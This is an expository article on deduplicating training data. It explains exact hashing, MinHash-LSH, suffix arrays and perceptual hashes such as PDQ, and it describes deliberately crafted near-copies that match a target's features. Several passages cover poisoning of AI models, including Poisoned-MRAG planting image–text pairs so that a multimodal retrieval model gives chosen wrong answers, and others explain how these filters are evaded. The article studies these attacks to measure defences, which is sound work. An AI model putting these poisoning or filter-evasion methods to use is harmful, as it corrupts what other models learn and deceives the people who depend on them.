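# Near-Duplicate Training Data That Matches a Target's Features, and What Deduplication Catches

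## What counts as a near-duplicate, and who adds it to a dataset

Deduplication is the removal of repeated items from a dataset, usually before someone trains a machine-learning model on it. Large training sets come mostly from the web or from merging older datasets, so the same photograph or news article appears many times. Identical files are easy to find. Items that have been resized, cropped, translated or given a new headline are harder, because someone has to decide how much two items can differ and still count as repeats. A *near-duplicate* is an item that is not identical to another but is close to it under a stated measure of distance.

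Most near-duplicates are accidental, but people can also make them on purpose. Someone can make a picture that looks nothing like a given photograph but that a neural network converts into almost the same numbers. A model that trains on this picture can learn much of what it would have learned from the photograph. How many of these deliberate *near-copies* deduplication catches depends first on how it measures the distance between images.

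### Four distances

The word "duplicate" needs a definition before it can be applied to a dataset. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, merged 1,034 public datasets of 3D medical scans and concluded that deduplication "cannot be reduced to a single well-defined operation". A dataset owner can choose a distance d and a threshold t, and treat items x and y as duplicates whenever d(x, y) ≤ t. Which items count as duplicates then depends mainly on the choice of d.

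The strictest definition counts two files as duplicates only if they are identical byte for byte. Dataset owners usually check this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely when any byte of the file changes. Editing the date in a photograph's metadata is therefore enough to stop it from matching the original.

The next, looser test compares pixels or tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads). For two images of the same size, one can add up the differences pixel by pixel. For two texts, the usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of short word sequences the texts share divided by the number that occur in either. A method called MinHash-LSH finds pairs with high Jaccard similarity without comparing every pair.

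Perceptual similarity is meant to capture whether a viewer would call two images the same picture. The standard tool is a perceptual hash, a short code designed to change little when someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits an image. The distance between two images is the number of positions at which their codes differ.

The last distance matters most for near-copies. An *encoder* is a network, or part of one, that turns an image or text into a list of numbers called the item's *features*, or embedding. If E is the encoder, the feature distance between x and y is d(E(x), E(y)). Semantic deduplication removes items that are too close by this measure. The distance depends on the encoder as well as the items, so a statement that two images "have the same features" is incomplete unless it specifies E.

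The same two texts can be near-duplicates for one model and distinct for another. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 web documents and made altered versions of each, some with scrambled capitals or dropped words and some translated into Chinese, French or German. For each version they computed the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that text would push the model's weights. In weaker models, the gradients mostly tracked surface details such as language and capitalisation, and those of a document and its translation could be no more similar than those of two unrelated documents. In more capable models, the gradients of a document and its translation lined up. Kazdan and colleagues therefore call two texts "effective duplicates" for a given model if the cosine similarity of their gradients (1 when they point the same way) is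 at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Gradients are not features in the strict sense, but whether two texts match in their features can depend on the model in the same way.

### One photograph under each distance

Suppose the original is a photograph of a lighthouse. One person re-saves it at lower quality. Another crops off a third of the image, and another repaints the scene in watercolour and uploads a scan. Someone else alters the pixels until no viewer would think of a lighthouse, but keeps the image's features almost unchanged under one particular encoder.

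| Change | Bytes | Pixels | Perceptual hash | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-saving | different | very close | very close | very close |
| Cropping | different | far | often far | close, if the encoder learned to recognise crops |
| Repainting | different | far | depends on whether light and dark areas still line up | close under an encoder that captures subject matter, probably far under one built to spot copies |
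| Crafted change | different | far | probably far | very close under the targeted encoder, uncertain under others |

These entries are inferred from how each distance works, not measured, though the rows for re-saving and cropping agree with results on real web images. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built an open image dataset and used a perceptual hash to find copies that differed only in compression or scaling. Flips, crops and colour shifts could put two versions of one picture as far apart under the hash as two unrelated pictures, so no threshold separated copies from unrelated images. An encoder trained for copy detection kept such copies close together.

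The watercolour is harder to place because encoders differ in what they preserve. General-purpose encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 capture a picture's meaning more than its identity as a copy, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026). That helps them match copies after heavy geometric changes, but they may also match two different photographs of the same object. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the owner is deduplicating.

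### Where looks and features part ways

In the top row of the table, everything except the byte comparison agrees. But images can also look alike and have very different features, or the reverse. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) shows both cases in a single set of pictures: visually indistinguishable pairs that the encoder placed far apart, and semantically unrelated images with almost identical embeddings, which an unmodified model put in the same class.

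Deduplicating by embedding alone can miss images that look alike but have different features, though a perceptual hash has a good chance of finding them. Images that look different but share features are harder for a defender to catch, because a person scrolling through the dataset sees nothing odd and comparing bytes or pixels doesn't reveal them.

In *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used two conditions to define a disguise x for a protected image c, given an unrelated base image b. The disguise must be within some distance of b in appearance, and its features E(x) must be within some distance of E(c). Neither condition requires x to resemble c. In their experiments, a standard tool for teaching an image generator a new concept from a few pictures reproduced the protected content after training on the disguises alone. In *Data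 Duplication*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) described copies of this kind, designed for image classifiers, as "functionally similar yet perceptually distinct".

### Why owners deduplicate, and at what point

Nobody set up deduplication to stop near-copies. Dataset owners had more ordinary reasons, and the tools reflect them.

One reason to deduplicate training data is to reduce memorization. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that over 1% of what its language models produced without a prompt was verbatim training text, and that deduplicating the data cut this about tenfold. Repetition also wastes training. The deduplicated datasets were up to 19% smaller, and models trained on them were no worse. Later work suggests that the waste grows with scale. Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on streams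 that drew repeatedly from a fixed pool of documents, and found that repetition hardly hurt the smaller models but increasingly hurt the larger ones.

Results for image classifiers are more mixed. In *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers*, Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues (2025) report that duplicating random images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, did not considerably improve accuracy, and reduced it when the model had also trained on adversarially perturbed inputs. In a toy problem with two classes of points, drawing 70% of the duplicates from one class raised accuracy on that class and lowered it on the other. In one setting, overall accuracy fell from 76% to 72%.

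Near-duplicates can also fall across training and test sets, which lets a model answer test items from memory. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 had duplicates, nearly all of them in the training set. On CIFAR-100, one common network had an error rate of 26.1% over the whole test set but only 2.9% on the images with a duplicate in training. In a later medical collection, Kirchhoff and colleagues found that 136 of 253 datasets overlapped at least partly with another, even though they counted the many datasets from one repository as a single dataset. Training on one public dataset and testing on another is therefore not necessarily a fair test.

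Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM × DATA*, list deduplication straight after data acquisition, before filtering, selection, mixing and synthesis. In practice, deduplication can happen at several stages. *MONET* started with 2.9 billion image–text pairs and ended with 103.8 million, with the largest cut coming from a minimum resolution and an aesthetic score. It deduplicated within each source, then across the merged and safety-filtered pool, then again with the copy-detection encoder, before checking source websites and watermarks.

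Deduplication happens before training, so the owner must choose an encoder to detect near-copies, and that encoder may have little in common with the model later trained on the data.

### The contributor

A *contributor* is anyone who can place items in a dataset, honestly or not. Contributors do not control the training run or the filter. Ye and colleagues assume someone who can add samples to a public dataset and upload it to a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face, where a model owner may later use it. Posting images on a website that a crawler will visit gives a person much the same access.

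Contributors differ in how much they know about the encoder. Lu and colleagues studied latent diffusion models, which are image generators whose encoder is a separate part that stays fixed while the rest trains. For widely used models, anyone can download the encoder, so the contributor can compute the same features that the generator will learn from. The contributor cannot do this with a classifier that the owner trains privately, so Ye and colleagues let their contributor use a public pretrained classifier as a stand-in. Success then depends on the two networks treating the near-copy alike, which they may not do.

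Someone might add a disguise to a dataset for several reasons. The first that Lu and colleagues discuss is to conceal the use of protected material. Under United States copyright law, as they describe it, it matters whether the accused had access to a work, and the natural way to show access is to look for the work in the training data. A disguise would pass that inspection while the model still learned from the work. They also treat the disguise as a special case of data poisoning, which means planting training items to influence a model's behaviour. They adapted a 2018 poisoning method designed to make a classifier mislabel one chosen image.

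The aim in Ye and colleagues is stranger. Their contributor adds near-copies of someone else's items and later asks the owner to delete them, as data-protection law allows for one's own data. The owner complies, perhaps even retraining from scratch. But the originals are still in the training set, so the model still behaves as if it had seen the deleted items, and the contributor accuses the owner of cheating. (Their unlearning experiment puts this dispute to the test.)

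### Accidents, which are most of the problem

Duplicates usually arise in other ways. Lee and colleagues found web pages that a program had generated from a template, changing only place names and dates, and news articles that several sites had published with small changes. One 61-word passage of wedding-decoration advice appeared 61,036 times in a single dataset. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes crawlers that visit the same page at different times and collect versions that differ just enough to fall below a token-overlap threshold. The 118,487 duplicate pairs in the medical collection came from ordinary reuse, in which one dataset was added to a second and the second to a third.

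Accidental duplicates come from a common source and generally keep some surface trace of it. People who craft near-copies keep as little of that trace as they can, so a deduplication threshold tuned on accidental duplicates is not guaranteed to catch crafted ones. Lu et al. and Ye et al. made their near-copies for experiments, and it is unknown how many exist in working datasets.

### Catch rate and false-match rate

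A method's *catch rate* is the share of true near-duplicates it flags, and its *false-match rate* is the share of distinct items it wrongly flags as duplicates. Suppose a filter checks 100 new items that are near-duplicates of stored items and 900 that are distinct. If it flags 80 of the near-duplicates and 9 of the distinct items, its catch rate is 80% and its false-match rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold reduces both rates.

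Papers often report a third figure, the share of flags that are correct, which here is 80 of 89. This share can be high even when a filter misses many duplicates. Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 1,000 flagged pairs by hand and found 989 true duplicates. Among 4,000 pairs that their method had not flagged, 974 were also duplicates, many of them different reconstructions or contrast phases of the same scan.

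Even a tiny false-match rate may be too high, because each new item is compared with every stored one. Kazempourradi and colleagues, writing about registries that trace where an image came from, say that a registry of millions of items needs a rate of at most one false match per ten million comparisons. Even at that rate, an item compared with a million others has roughly a one-in-ten chance of a wrong match. The best copy detectors in their benchmark found 75.5% of transformed images at this rate.

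Errors also spread when a method groups its matches, because if A matches B and B matches C, all three land in one cluster. The classifier in *VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made no false matches on the labelled test pairs, but over the whole test set its clusters joined 7.7 million pairs of records that showed different things. Limiting cluster size reduced this to 385 pairs.

The catch rate also has a weakness, because it averages over whatever near-duplicates the tester included. If five of the 100 in the example were near-copies and the filter missed all five, the catch rate would still be 80%. Liu and colleagues saw how much the mix matters even without any crafting. A classifier that used only image features scored 0.9997 on the original records and 0 on the most heavily edited versions, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding duplicates and avoiding false matches.

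Someone also has to decide which candidate pairs are true near-duplicates. Barz and Denzler found that a threshold on feature distance alone would have let in many false positives, so they inspected the candidate pairs themselves and counted two images as near-duplicates if both came from the same camera shot. That rule is sensible for cleaning a test set, but it would classify a near-copy made from an unrelated photograph as different, and a filter that flagged the near-copy would be counted as making a false match.

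## Exact hashing and token-overlap matching

The filters that need the least compute compare the bytes or words of items directly, without an encoder. They are still the usual first pass over training data because they are practical to run on billions of documents. They work well on accidental copies, which tend to keep most of their original wording. For other copies, their success depends on how much of the wording has changed, and a few changed words can be enough to make them miss a copy.

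### Hashing whole items

To deduplicate by hash, a program computes a cryptographic hash of each item, commonly with SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit code for a file of any size. If the code is already in the program's table, the item is a copy and the program drops it. Otherwise the program adds the code to the table and keeps the item. Each item needs only one lookup, so the work grows in proportion to the number of items, whereas the work of comparing every pair would grow with the square of that number. Two different files could in principle produce the same code, but no such pair is publicly known for SHA-256, so the false-match rate is effectively zero.

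Exact hashing also requires no threshold. Schelpe (2026), in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, points out that the procedure is equivalent to putting the items into a mathematical set, so any two correct programs produce the same result. (Schelpe's company makes a byte-exact filter, a possible conflict of interest in the comparisons below.) How much the procedure removes depends on where the data came from. In 22.2 million passages from six curated retrieval benchmarks, Schelpe found 35,522 exact repeats, or 0.16%. In a small collection of Wikipedia revisions, preprint versions, and question-and-answer pages, 143 of 1,526 passages were exact repeats, or about 9%. The filter removed nothing from a set of paraphrased passages.

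Dataset owners sometimes hash only part of each item, which catches copies that differ elsewhere. C4, a large collection of web pages, was deduplicated by hashing each paragraph, and RealNews, a collection of news articles, by hashing only the first 100 characters of each article. In 2021, Lee and colleagues checked both datasets with a looser method and found that 3.04% of the training documents in C4 and 13.63% in RealNews still had near-duplicates.

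The most direct test of hashing on images made to match another item's features comes from an attack on a retrieval database, which a model searches while answering a question. The filter works the same way on this kind of database as on a training set. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added five image–text pairs for each targeted question, intended to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. They then removed every pair whose image had the same SHA-256 hash as another image.

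In the "dirty-label" version of the attack, all five planted pairs for a question contained an exact copy of the question's image. Hashing removed four of the five. The attack's success rate fell from 98% to 54% on a database of 481,782 pairs, and from 96% to 78% on a second database. In the "clean-label" version, the attackers generated new images and altered them so that the features of each planted pair were close to those of the question. With hashing, the success rates stayed at 94% and 88%, presumably because no two files were identical.

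Like near-copies, the clean-label images match a target's features without matching any other item's bytes. Deduplication keeps one item from each group of copies, and in the dirty-label result, one remaining pair was enough to mislead the model on more than half of the targeted questions.

### Finding repeated passages with a suffix array

A hash of a whole document also won't reveal a passage copied into otherwise new text. Lee and colleagues instead searched for any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once in a dataset. They cut out the repeated run and kept the rest of the document.

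Comparing every passage with every other would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues used a suffix array. A *suffix* is everything from some position in a sequence to its end. A *suffix array* lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order of the suffixes. Their example is the word "banana", whose suffixes in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", which start at positions 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3.

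Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same text next to each other. "Ana" and "anana" are neighbours in the list and share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs at both position 4 and position 2. To deduplicate a dataset, the program joins all its documents into one sequence, builds the array, and goes through the list once, comparing the beginning of each suffix with that of the next. If two neighbours share at least their first 50 tokens, the program has found a repeated passage. Building the array takes time proportional to the length of the text, and storing it takes 8 bytes per token.

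This procedure marked 7.18% of training tokens in C4 and 19.4% in RealNews as part of a repeated passage. It marked only 0.76% in a third dataset of single sentences from news commentary. About 90% of the entries in that dataset were shorter than 50 tokens, so even a word-for-word copy could not qualify.

The 50-token minimum also makes the method sensitive to small edits, because one changed token splits a matching run in two. If someone changes five evenly spaced words in a 100-word text, the longest unchanged runs are about 16 words, well under 50 tokens. Web pages generated from a template have similarly short matching runs, because a new place name or date interrupts the text every few words. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second method alongside the suffix array that tolerates scattered differences. The two methods overlapped a good deal, with 77% of the C4 documents removed by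 the second method also containing a repeated 50-token run.

### How MinHash-LSH works

The second method was MinHash-LSH, which looks for pairs of documents whose sets of short word sequences have a high Jaccard similarity, S.

Computing S for one pair of documents is easy, but a large dataset has too many pairs to compare them all. The main web portion of *MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a training dataset of mathematical text, has 106.5 million documents even after deduplication, which form about 5.7 quadrillion pairs. MinHash-LSH makes the problem manageable by shrinking each document to a short list of numbers and comparing only documents whose lists partly match.

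*FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A program cuts each document into sequences of a few words, each starting one word after the previous one. It then applies a hash function to every sequence in the document and keeps only the smallest value. It repeats this with many different hash functions, often a hundred or more. The list of smallest values is the document's *signature*.

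Signatures are useful because the chance that two documents have the same smallest value under any one hash function is S, the fraction of their pooled sequences that appears in both. A good hash function in effect puts the pooled sequences in a random order, so each is equally likely to come first. The documents' smallest values match if both contain the first sequence and differ if only one does, except in rare cases where two sequences hash to the same number.

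The program next divides each signature into r groups of b values and uses each group as the label of a bucket. Each document goes into r buckets, and two documents share a bucket only if all b values in that group agree. The program compares only pairs that share at least one bucket. In many pipelines, it then calculates the proportion of positions at which the full signatures agree and calls the pair duplicates if that proportion exceeds a threshold.

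The chance that a pair gets as far as this comparison follows directly. All b values in one group agree with probability S^b, so the group fails to match with probability 1 − S^b. All r groups fail with probability (1 − S^b)^r. The pair shares at least one bucket, and so gets compared, with probability

P = 1 − (1 − S^b)^r

Here, as in Zhou and colleagues' paper, b is the number of hashes per bucket and r is the number of buckets. Other papers swap the two letters, so the same values of b and r can describe different settings in different papers.

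A larger b makes a pair less likely to share any given bucket, and a larger r gives the pair more chances to share one. Zhou and colleagues had enough computing capacity for 110 to 128 hashes per document. They wanted P to fall quickly once S dropped below a target similarity. They considered targets of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and training experiments helped them choose 0.75, with b = 10 and r = 11. At that setting, P is about 99% for a pair with S = 0.9, 47% at 0.75, and 6 or 7% at 0.6. P therefore falls gradually around the target, and a pair exactly at the target has a roughly even chance of being missed.

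### Why a few scattered edits matter so much

A text of 100 words contains 96 five-word sequences, one starting at each of the first 96 words. Suppose these are all different, and someone changes a single word near the middle. Five sequences contained that word, so the two versions share the other 91. The changed version also has five new sequences, so 101 occur in at least one version. That gives S = 91/101, or about 0.90. With ten hashes per bucket and eleven buckets, P is about 99%, so the program will almost certainly compare the two versions.

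Five changes, spaced far enough apart that no sequence contains two of them, replace 25 of the original sequences with new ones. S is now 71/121, or about 0.59, and P is about 5%, so the program will probably never compare the two texts, even though 95% of their words are the same and a reader would hardly notice a difference.

The table gives the steps in between. The last column uses the setting of Lee and colleagues, who could afford 9,000 hashes per document.

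| Changed words out of 100 | Shared sequences | Sequences in either | S | P with b = 10, r = 11 | P with b = 20, r = 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 101 | 0.90 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 86 | 106 | 0.81 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 81 | 111 | 0.73 | 38% | 56% |
| 4 | 76 | 116 | 0.66 | 15% | 9% |
| 5 | 71 | 121 | 0.59 | 5% | 1% |

The drop is steep because several effects compound. Each word belongs to five overlapping sequences, so changing 5% of the words breaks 26% of the sequences. Each broken sequence lowers S both by leaving the shared set and by adding a new sequence to the total. Finally, the bucket step raises S to the tenth power, which turns 0.90 into about 0.35 and 0.59 into about 0.005. With eleven tries, a match is nearly certain at 0.35 but unlikely at 0.005.

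The position of the changes also matters. If the five changed words are next to each other, they break only nine sequences, S stays at about 0.83, and P is about 84%. Length matters too, because five scattered changes in a 1,000-word article leave S at about 0.95, and the program is practically certain to compare the two versions. MinHash-LSH responds to the density of changes, so it works well on a lightly edited news article but badly on a short text with scattered word replacements.

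Using 9,000 hashes instead of 110 does not fix this. As the last column shows, the extra hashes make the slope steeper, so pairs above the target become more likely to match and pairs well below it become less likely. This is usually what an owner wants. The same 110 hashes can also form 22 buckets of 5, which is a more forgiving setting. The pair with five changes would then have about an 80% chance of being compared. But the chance for a pair with S = 0.3, which might be two unrelated pages with the same menus and legal notices, would rise from about 0.006% to about 5%. Such pairs would produce about 800 times as many pointless comparisons, and 800 times as many wrongful removals if the pipeline treats a shared bucket as proof of duplication.

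These methods find copies that keep most of the original's words in order. A translation shares almost no five-word sequences with its source, so S is close to zero and no reasonable choice of b and r will flag the pair, even though a capable model may learn nearly the same thing from both.

### What the measurements cover

MinHash-LSH finds more duplicates than exact hashing. Schelpe ran both on 13,197 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Byte-exact matching captured 5.81%, while MinHash-LSH, using three-word sequences, 64 hashes and a threshold of 0.9, captured 31.32%.

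Schelpe calls these percentages of duplicates but does not say how anyone established which prompts were duplicates. It seems safer to read them as percentages of prompts flagged, which would be roughly 770 and 4,130 prompts. On that reading, more than four-fifths of the prompts that MinHash-LSH flagged had no byte-identical partner. We don't know how many of the additional matches were correct. A 64-hash signature gives only a fairly rough estimate of S, so some pairs with S below 0.9 will have passed.

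Papers that build faster versions of MinHash-LSH usually measure whether the shortcuts miss any matches. Son, Kim and Lee (2025) wrote *SEDD*, a version for graphics processors that can deduplicate 1.2 trillion tokens in about three hours on 32 of them. To check it, they sampled a million RealNews articles and compared every signature with every other, without buckets. This exhaustive search flagged 289,229 documents. SEDD flagged 283,264, including 281,355 of the same documents, or about 97% of the exhaustive list. The Jaccard similarity between the two lists was 0.966, and it was 0.956 on a sample of 100,000 articles.

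Son and colleagues say that web-scale text has no labelled ground truth, and they call the exhaustive search a pseudo-ground truth. The search is approximate even as a measure of word overlap. They used 128 hashes and a threshold of 0.8, and a similarity estimate from 128 hashes is typically off by three or four percentage points near that threshold. Two exhaustive searches with different hash functions would therefore disagree about some borderline pairs, so part of the gap between 0.966 and 1 may be due to chance.

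Bore and colleagues made a similar check at a lower threshold. They took three million documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and spent five days comparing all pairs of signatures to find those with a similarity of at least 0.7. A standard MinHash-LSH pipeline found 92% of the near-duplicates in two hours. The other existing tools they tried found between 51% and 82%. Larger collections were too big to search exhaustively, so they used the standard pipeline's output as the reference. At 30 million documents, their own system found between 94% and 97% of the near-duplicates in that reference, which came from a method that had missed 8% in the smaller test.

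These are good results for engineers who want MinHash to run faster, but they don't measure how many reworded copies a program catches. The reference list contains only pairs whose wording overlaps. A paraphrase with S = 0.2 is not on the list, so a program could agree perfectly with exhaustive MinHash while missing every paraphrase and translation in the dataset. Bore and colleagues note that equivalence in meaning is a different problem from the one they address. A score of 0.97 against MinHash therefore doesn't show how many near-copies a filter would catch if their makers kept the features and changed the words.

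High word overlap can also make documents with different information look like duplicates. Son and colleagues print the openings of two RealNews articles about shares, which are identical except for the company's name and ticker symbol. MinHash-LSH treats the articles as duplicates. Removing one reduces repeated training on the same boilerplate, but also removes that article's information about its company.

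### A pipeline in current use

MinHash-LSH dates from the 1990s, and large developers still rely on it. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, describe a version that the AI company Zyphra has used on more than 30 billion documents. Zyphra's collection keeps growing, so the program stores the bucket labels of earlier documents on disk and checks each new release against them. It removes any new document that shares at least one bucket with a stored document, without a final comparison, so P in the formula is the probability of removal. To test whether the program applied this rule correctly, Yang and colleagues used artificial near-duplicates with S = 0.9 and distinct items with S = 0. They did not test values in between, where lightly reworded texts fall.

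The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a longer sequence of checks. Beam is Reflection's first open-weight language model, initially trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection used the same process to deduplicate all the sources in that initial training data, first within each source and then across the whole mixture.

It first hashes each document's content to remove exact copies, then uses MinHash-LSH to find candidate pairs. For each pair, the program computes a token-level edit distance, which is the number of tokens it would need to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other, scaled to the documents' length. If the two are similar enough, it removes the one that ranks lower on source priority and estimated quality. To save time, it sometimes removes documents by rank without completing the edit-distance check when clusters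 are very repetitive or documents are very long.

The edit-distance check makes up for a weakness of MinHash, which records the sequences two documents share but mostly ignores their order. However, the check cannot recover pairs that MinHash failed to propose. Lee and colleagues used the same combination in 2021 and accepted pairs with an edit similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The 100-word text with five changed words has an edit similarity to its original of about 0.95, so it would pass easily. But under their MinHash setting, only about 1% of such pairs would reach the check, so MinHash limits how much lightly edited text the whole pipeline catches.

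Fuzzy deduplication cut Reflection's web data from 111.0 to 52.7 trillion tokens (52.6%). The share removed ranged from 36.0% of the mathematical pages to 53.4% of the general English ones. These percentages reflect how repetitive the web is and how strict the settings were, but they don't measure what share of the true near-duplicates the process found. Reflection says it designed the process for high recall and speed and accepted some false positives, but its account of deduplication includes no rate for either kind of error. By contrast, it reports that its filter for pages with garbled, repeating text caught 92.0% of the bad pages and wrongly flagged 0.06% of the clean ones.

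When two documents match, the program keeps the one with the better rank, which may not be the original. A copy on a well-regarded site could replace the original on an obscure one. Zyphra's system instead favors whichever release came first. Which version remains hardly matters if the goal is only to avoid repetition, but someone trying to keep planted items out may find that a successful match still leaves the planted one in the dataset.

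Reflection ran a separate check to keep test questions out of the training data, a step called *decontamination*. Jaccard similarity would be a poor measure here. If a 100-token question appears word for word in a 10,000-token web page, its sequences make up less than 1% of the page's, so S is below 0.01. Reflection instead computed the fraction of the question's distinct 13-token sequences that occurred anywhere in the training document, and removed the document if the fraction was at least 30%. Zhou and colleagues also used 13-token sequences, checking their documents against 12 mathematical benchmarks and removing about 0.01%.

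Sequences of 13 tokens rarely coincide by accident, so matching on them produces few false matches. But they are easier to break than sequences of five, because a single changed token can disrupt 13 of them. The 30% rule allows for some changed tokens, but not for a question rewritten throughout. For its competitive-programming data, Reflection therefore added embedding comparisons to flag possible paraphrases, and had a language model judge whether a solution in the training data would solve a test problem with only mechanical changes.

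## Perceptual hashing of images

Photographs can't be reliably matched pixel by pixel, the way text is matched word by word, because even re-saving an image can change most of its pixels slightly. Traditional perceptual hashes avoid this problem by recording only the broad pattern of light and dark.

Technology companies built the best-known perceptual hashes to find copies of known illegal images. Microsoft released PhotoDNA in 2009, Facebook released PDQ in 2019, and Apple released NeuralHash in 2021. Dataset owners can use the same tools to find duplicates, but most researchers who study them test whether someone could get a banned image past a filter, so their results need some reinterpretation before they apply to deduplication.

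### From image to bits

PDQ's code is public. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), PDQ owes much to an older algorithm, pHash, though Facebook wrote it from scratch. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) outlines how PDQ works.

A program first converts the image to shades of grey and shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels. It then compares this small image with a set of wave patterns, each with a certain number of light and dark bands across and down. For a pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down, the strength of the match is

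C(u, v) = (1/32) Σ B(x, y) · cos[π(x + ½)u / 64] · cos[π(y + ½)v / 64]

Here B(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel in column x and row y, both counted from 0 to 63, and the sum runs over all 4,096 pixels. C(1, 1), for example, is large when the top-left and bottom-right quarters of the picture are brighter than the other two. This calculation is the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses.

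PDQ keeps the 256 strengths for which u and v both lie between 1 and 16. It finds their median and writes a 1 for each strength above it and a 0 for the rest, producing a 256-bit code. It also assigns the image a quality score, because a nearly blank picture has too little pattern to give a reliable code.

These steps discard much of what an ordinary edit changes. Compression mostly alters fine detail and has little effect on the coarse patterns. Brightening every pixel by the same amount affects only the pattern with no waves, which PDQ leaves out. Raising the contrast multiplies every strength by the same factor, so the same half stays above the median.

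The pHash algorithm works the same way, with a 32 × 32 image and 64 patterns. Two cruder hashes, aHash and dHash, don't use waves. For aHash, a program shrinks the image to 8 × 8 pixels and records which ones are brighter than average. For dHash, it records whether each pixel is brighter than its neighbour.

A learned hash replaces the fixed patterns with a neural network. NeuralHash uses a trained encoder to turn an image into a list of numbers, then rounds the list to 96 bits. Comparing two NeuralHash codes therefore gives a coarse measure of feature distance. Copy-detection encoders such as SSCD can also produce hashes this way. A network can be trained to give a tilted or cropped photograph nearly the same code as the original, which fixed wave patterns cannot do. The disadvantage is that the individual bits have no simple interpretation.

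### Hamming distance and the match threshold

The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. Suppose a small hash uses eight patterns, with strengths of 9, 5, −4, 2, −7, −0.1, 0.3 and −3. The median is 0.1, so the hash is 11010010. After someone re-saves the image, the sixth strength rises to 0.2 and the seventh falls to 0, while the others stay about the same. The hash becomes 11010100, which differs from the original in two positions. An unrelated picture might have the hash 10011001, which differs from the original in four positions, or half of them. With a threshold of 2, only the re-saved image matches.

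Bits change in pairs in this example because half the strengths always lie above the median, so if one rises above it, another must fall below it. The same is true of PDQ, except for images of very low quality.

PDQ hashes have 256 bits, so two unrelated hashes should differ in about 128 positions. PDQ's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two images as a match if their hashes differ in 31 or fewer positions, and discarding hashes with a quality score of 49 or less. Some researchers use a threshold of 30 instead, which makes almost no difference because two hashes nearly always differ in an even number of positions.

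The hashes of unrelated photographs are more alike than they would be if each bit were an independent coin flip. With independent bits, a distance of 31 between unrelated images would practically never occur. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, found that some bits were more often 1 than 0 within a given collection, and suggest this is because pictures of one genre tend to share a layout, such as a head and shoulders against a plain background. A collection of product photographs or medical scans may therefore produce more false matches than a varied one at the same threshold.

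### Ordinary edits

Dalins and Boudry, who worked for the Australian Federal Police, and a third researcher tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten child-exploitation investigations. They edited each image in several ways and measured how much each edit changed its hash.

| Edit | Result at a threshold of 30 |
|---|---|
| Converting to another file format | 99.96% matched |
| Shrinking to 256 pixels on the longer side | nearly all matched |
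| Shrinking to 64 pixels | most matched, but with many misses |
| Adding a short piece of text | the large majority matched |
| Adding an opaque logo in one corner | just over half missed |
| Cropping | missed even when the crop removed less than 5% |
| Rotating | matches fell away sharply beyond about 5 degrees |

About 95% of the format changes left the hash unchanged. Cropping and rotation change it a lot because the wave patterns are fixed to the frame. When someone trims an edge, the rest of the picture stretches to fill the frame and lines up differently with every pattern. After a crop of around 20%, the hash distances were close to those between random images.

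PDQ can also produce extra hashes for flipped and quarter-turned versions of an image. With these, the closest hash to a cropped image was about 57 bits away on average, so an owner would need a threshold near 60 to benefit. That threshold would make searches slower and produce more false matches.

PDQ's designers say it is for images that people have altered "non-adversarially", meaning without trying to defeat the match. Dalins and colleagues argue that cropping and rotation should count as adversarial because they change so much of what the image shows. That may be reasonable in police work, but people crop photographs on the web to fit a page layout, so missed crops are ordinary failures for the owner of a web-scale dataset.

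### Deliberate changes

An attacker might make small changes to a banned image so that its perceptual hash no longer matches (evasion), or alter an innocent image so that its hash matches that of an unrelated one (a forced collision). In a training set, evasion would let a recognizable copy of a known picture stay in, while a collision could make the filter delete a picture that isn't a duplicate.

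Jain and colleagues studied how to evade scanning in messaging apps that would check images on the user's phone before encrypting them. Their attacker has one of the banned images, knows the threshold, and can compute the hash of any image as often as necessary, but does not need to know how the hash works. This is called *black-box* access. An attacker with *white-box* access knows the full algorithm. The researchers tested aHash, dHash, PDQ, pHash, and a version of pHash without the final rounding to bits. In each of ten runs, they tried to alter 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large public set of photographs, at three thresholds per hash. Every image evaded every hash, except one image under aHash in one run.

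A higher threshold forces an attacker to make larger changes, but it also produces more false matches. Jain and colleagues estimated how many innocent images WhatsApp would flag each day if its users shared 4.5 billion images a day and the database held 100,000. For PDQ, they estimated about 1 million at a threshold of 70, 130 million at 85 and 1.6 billion at 90, and the attack still worked at 90.

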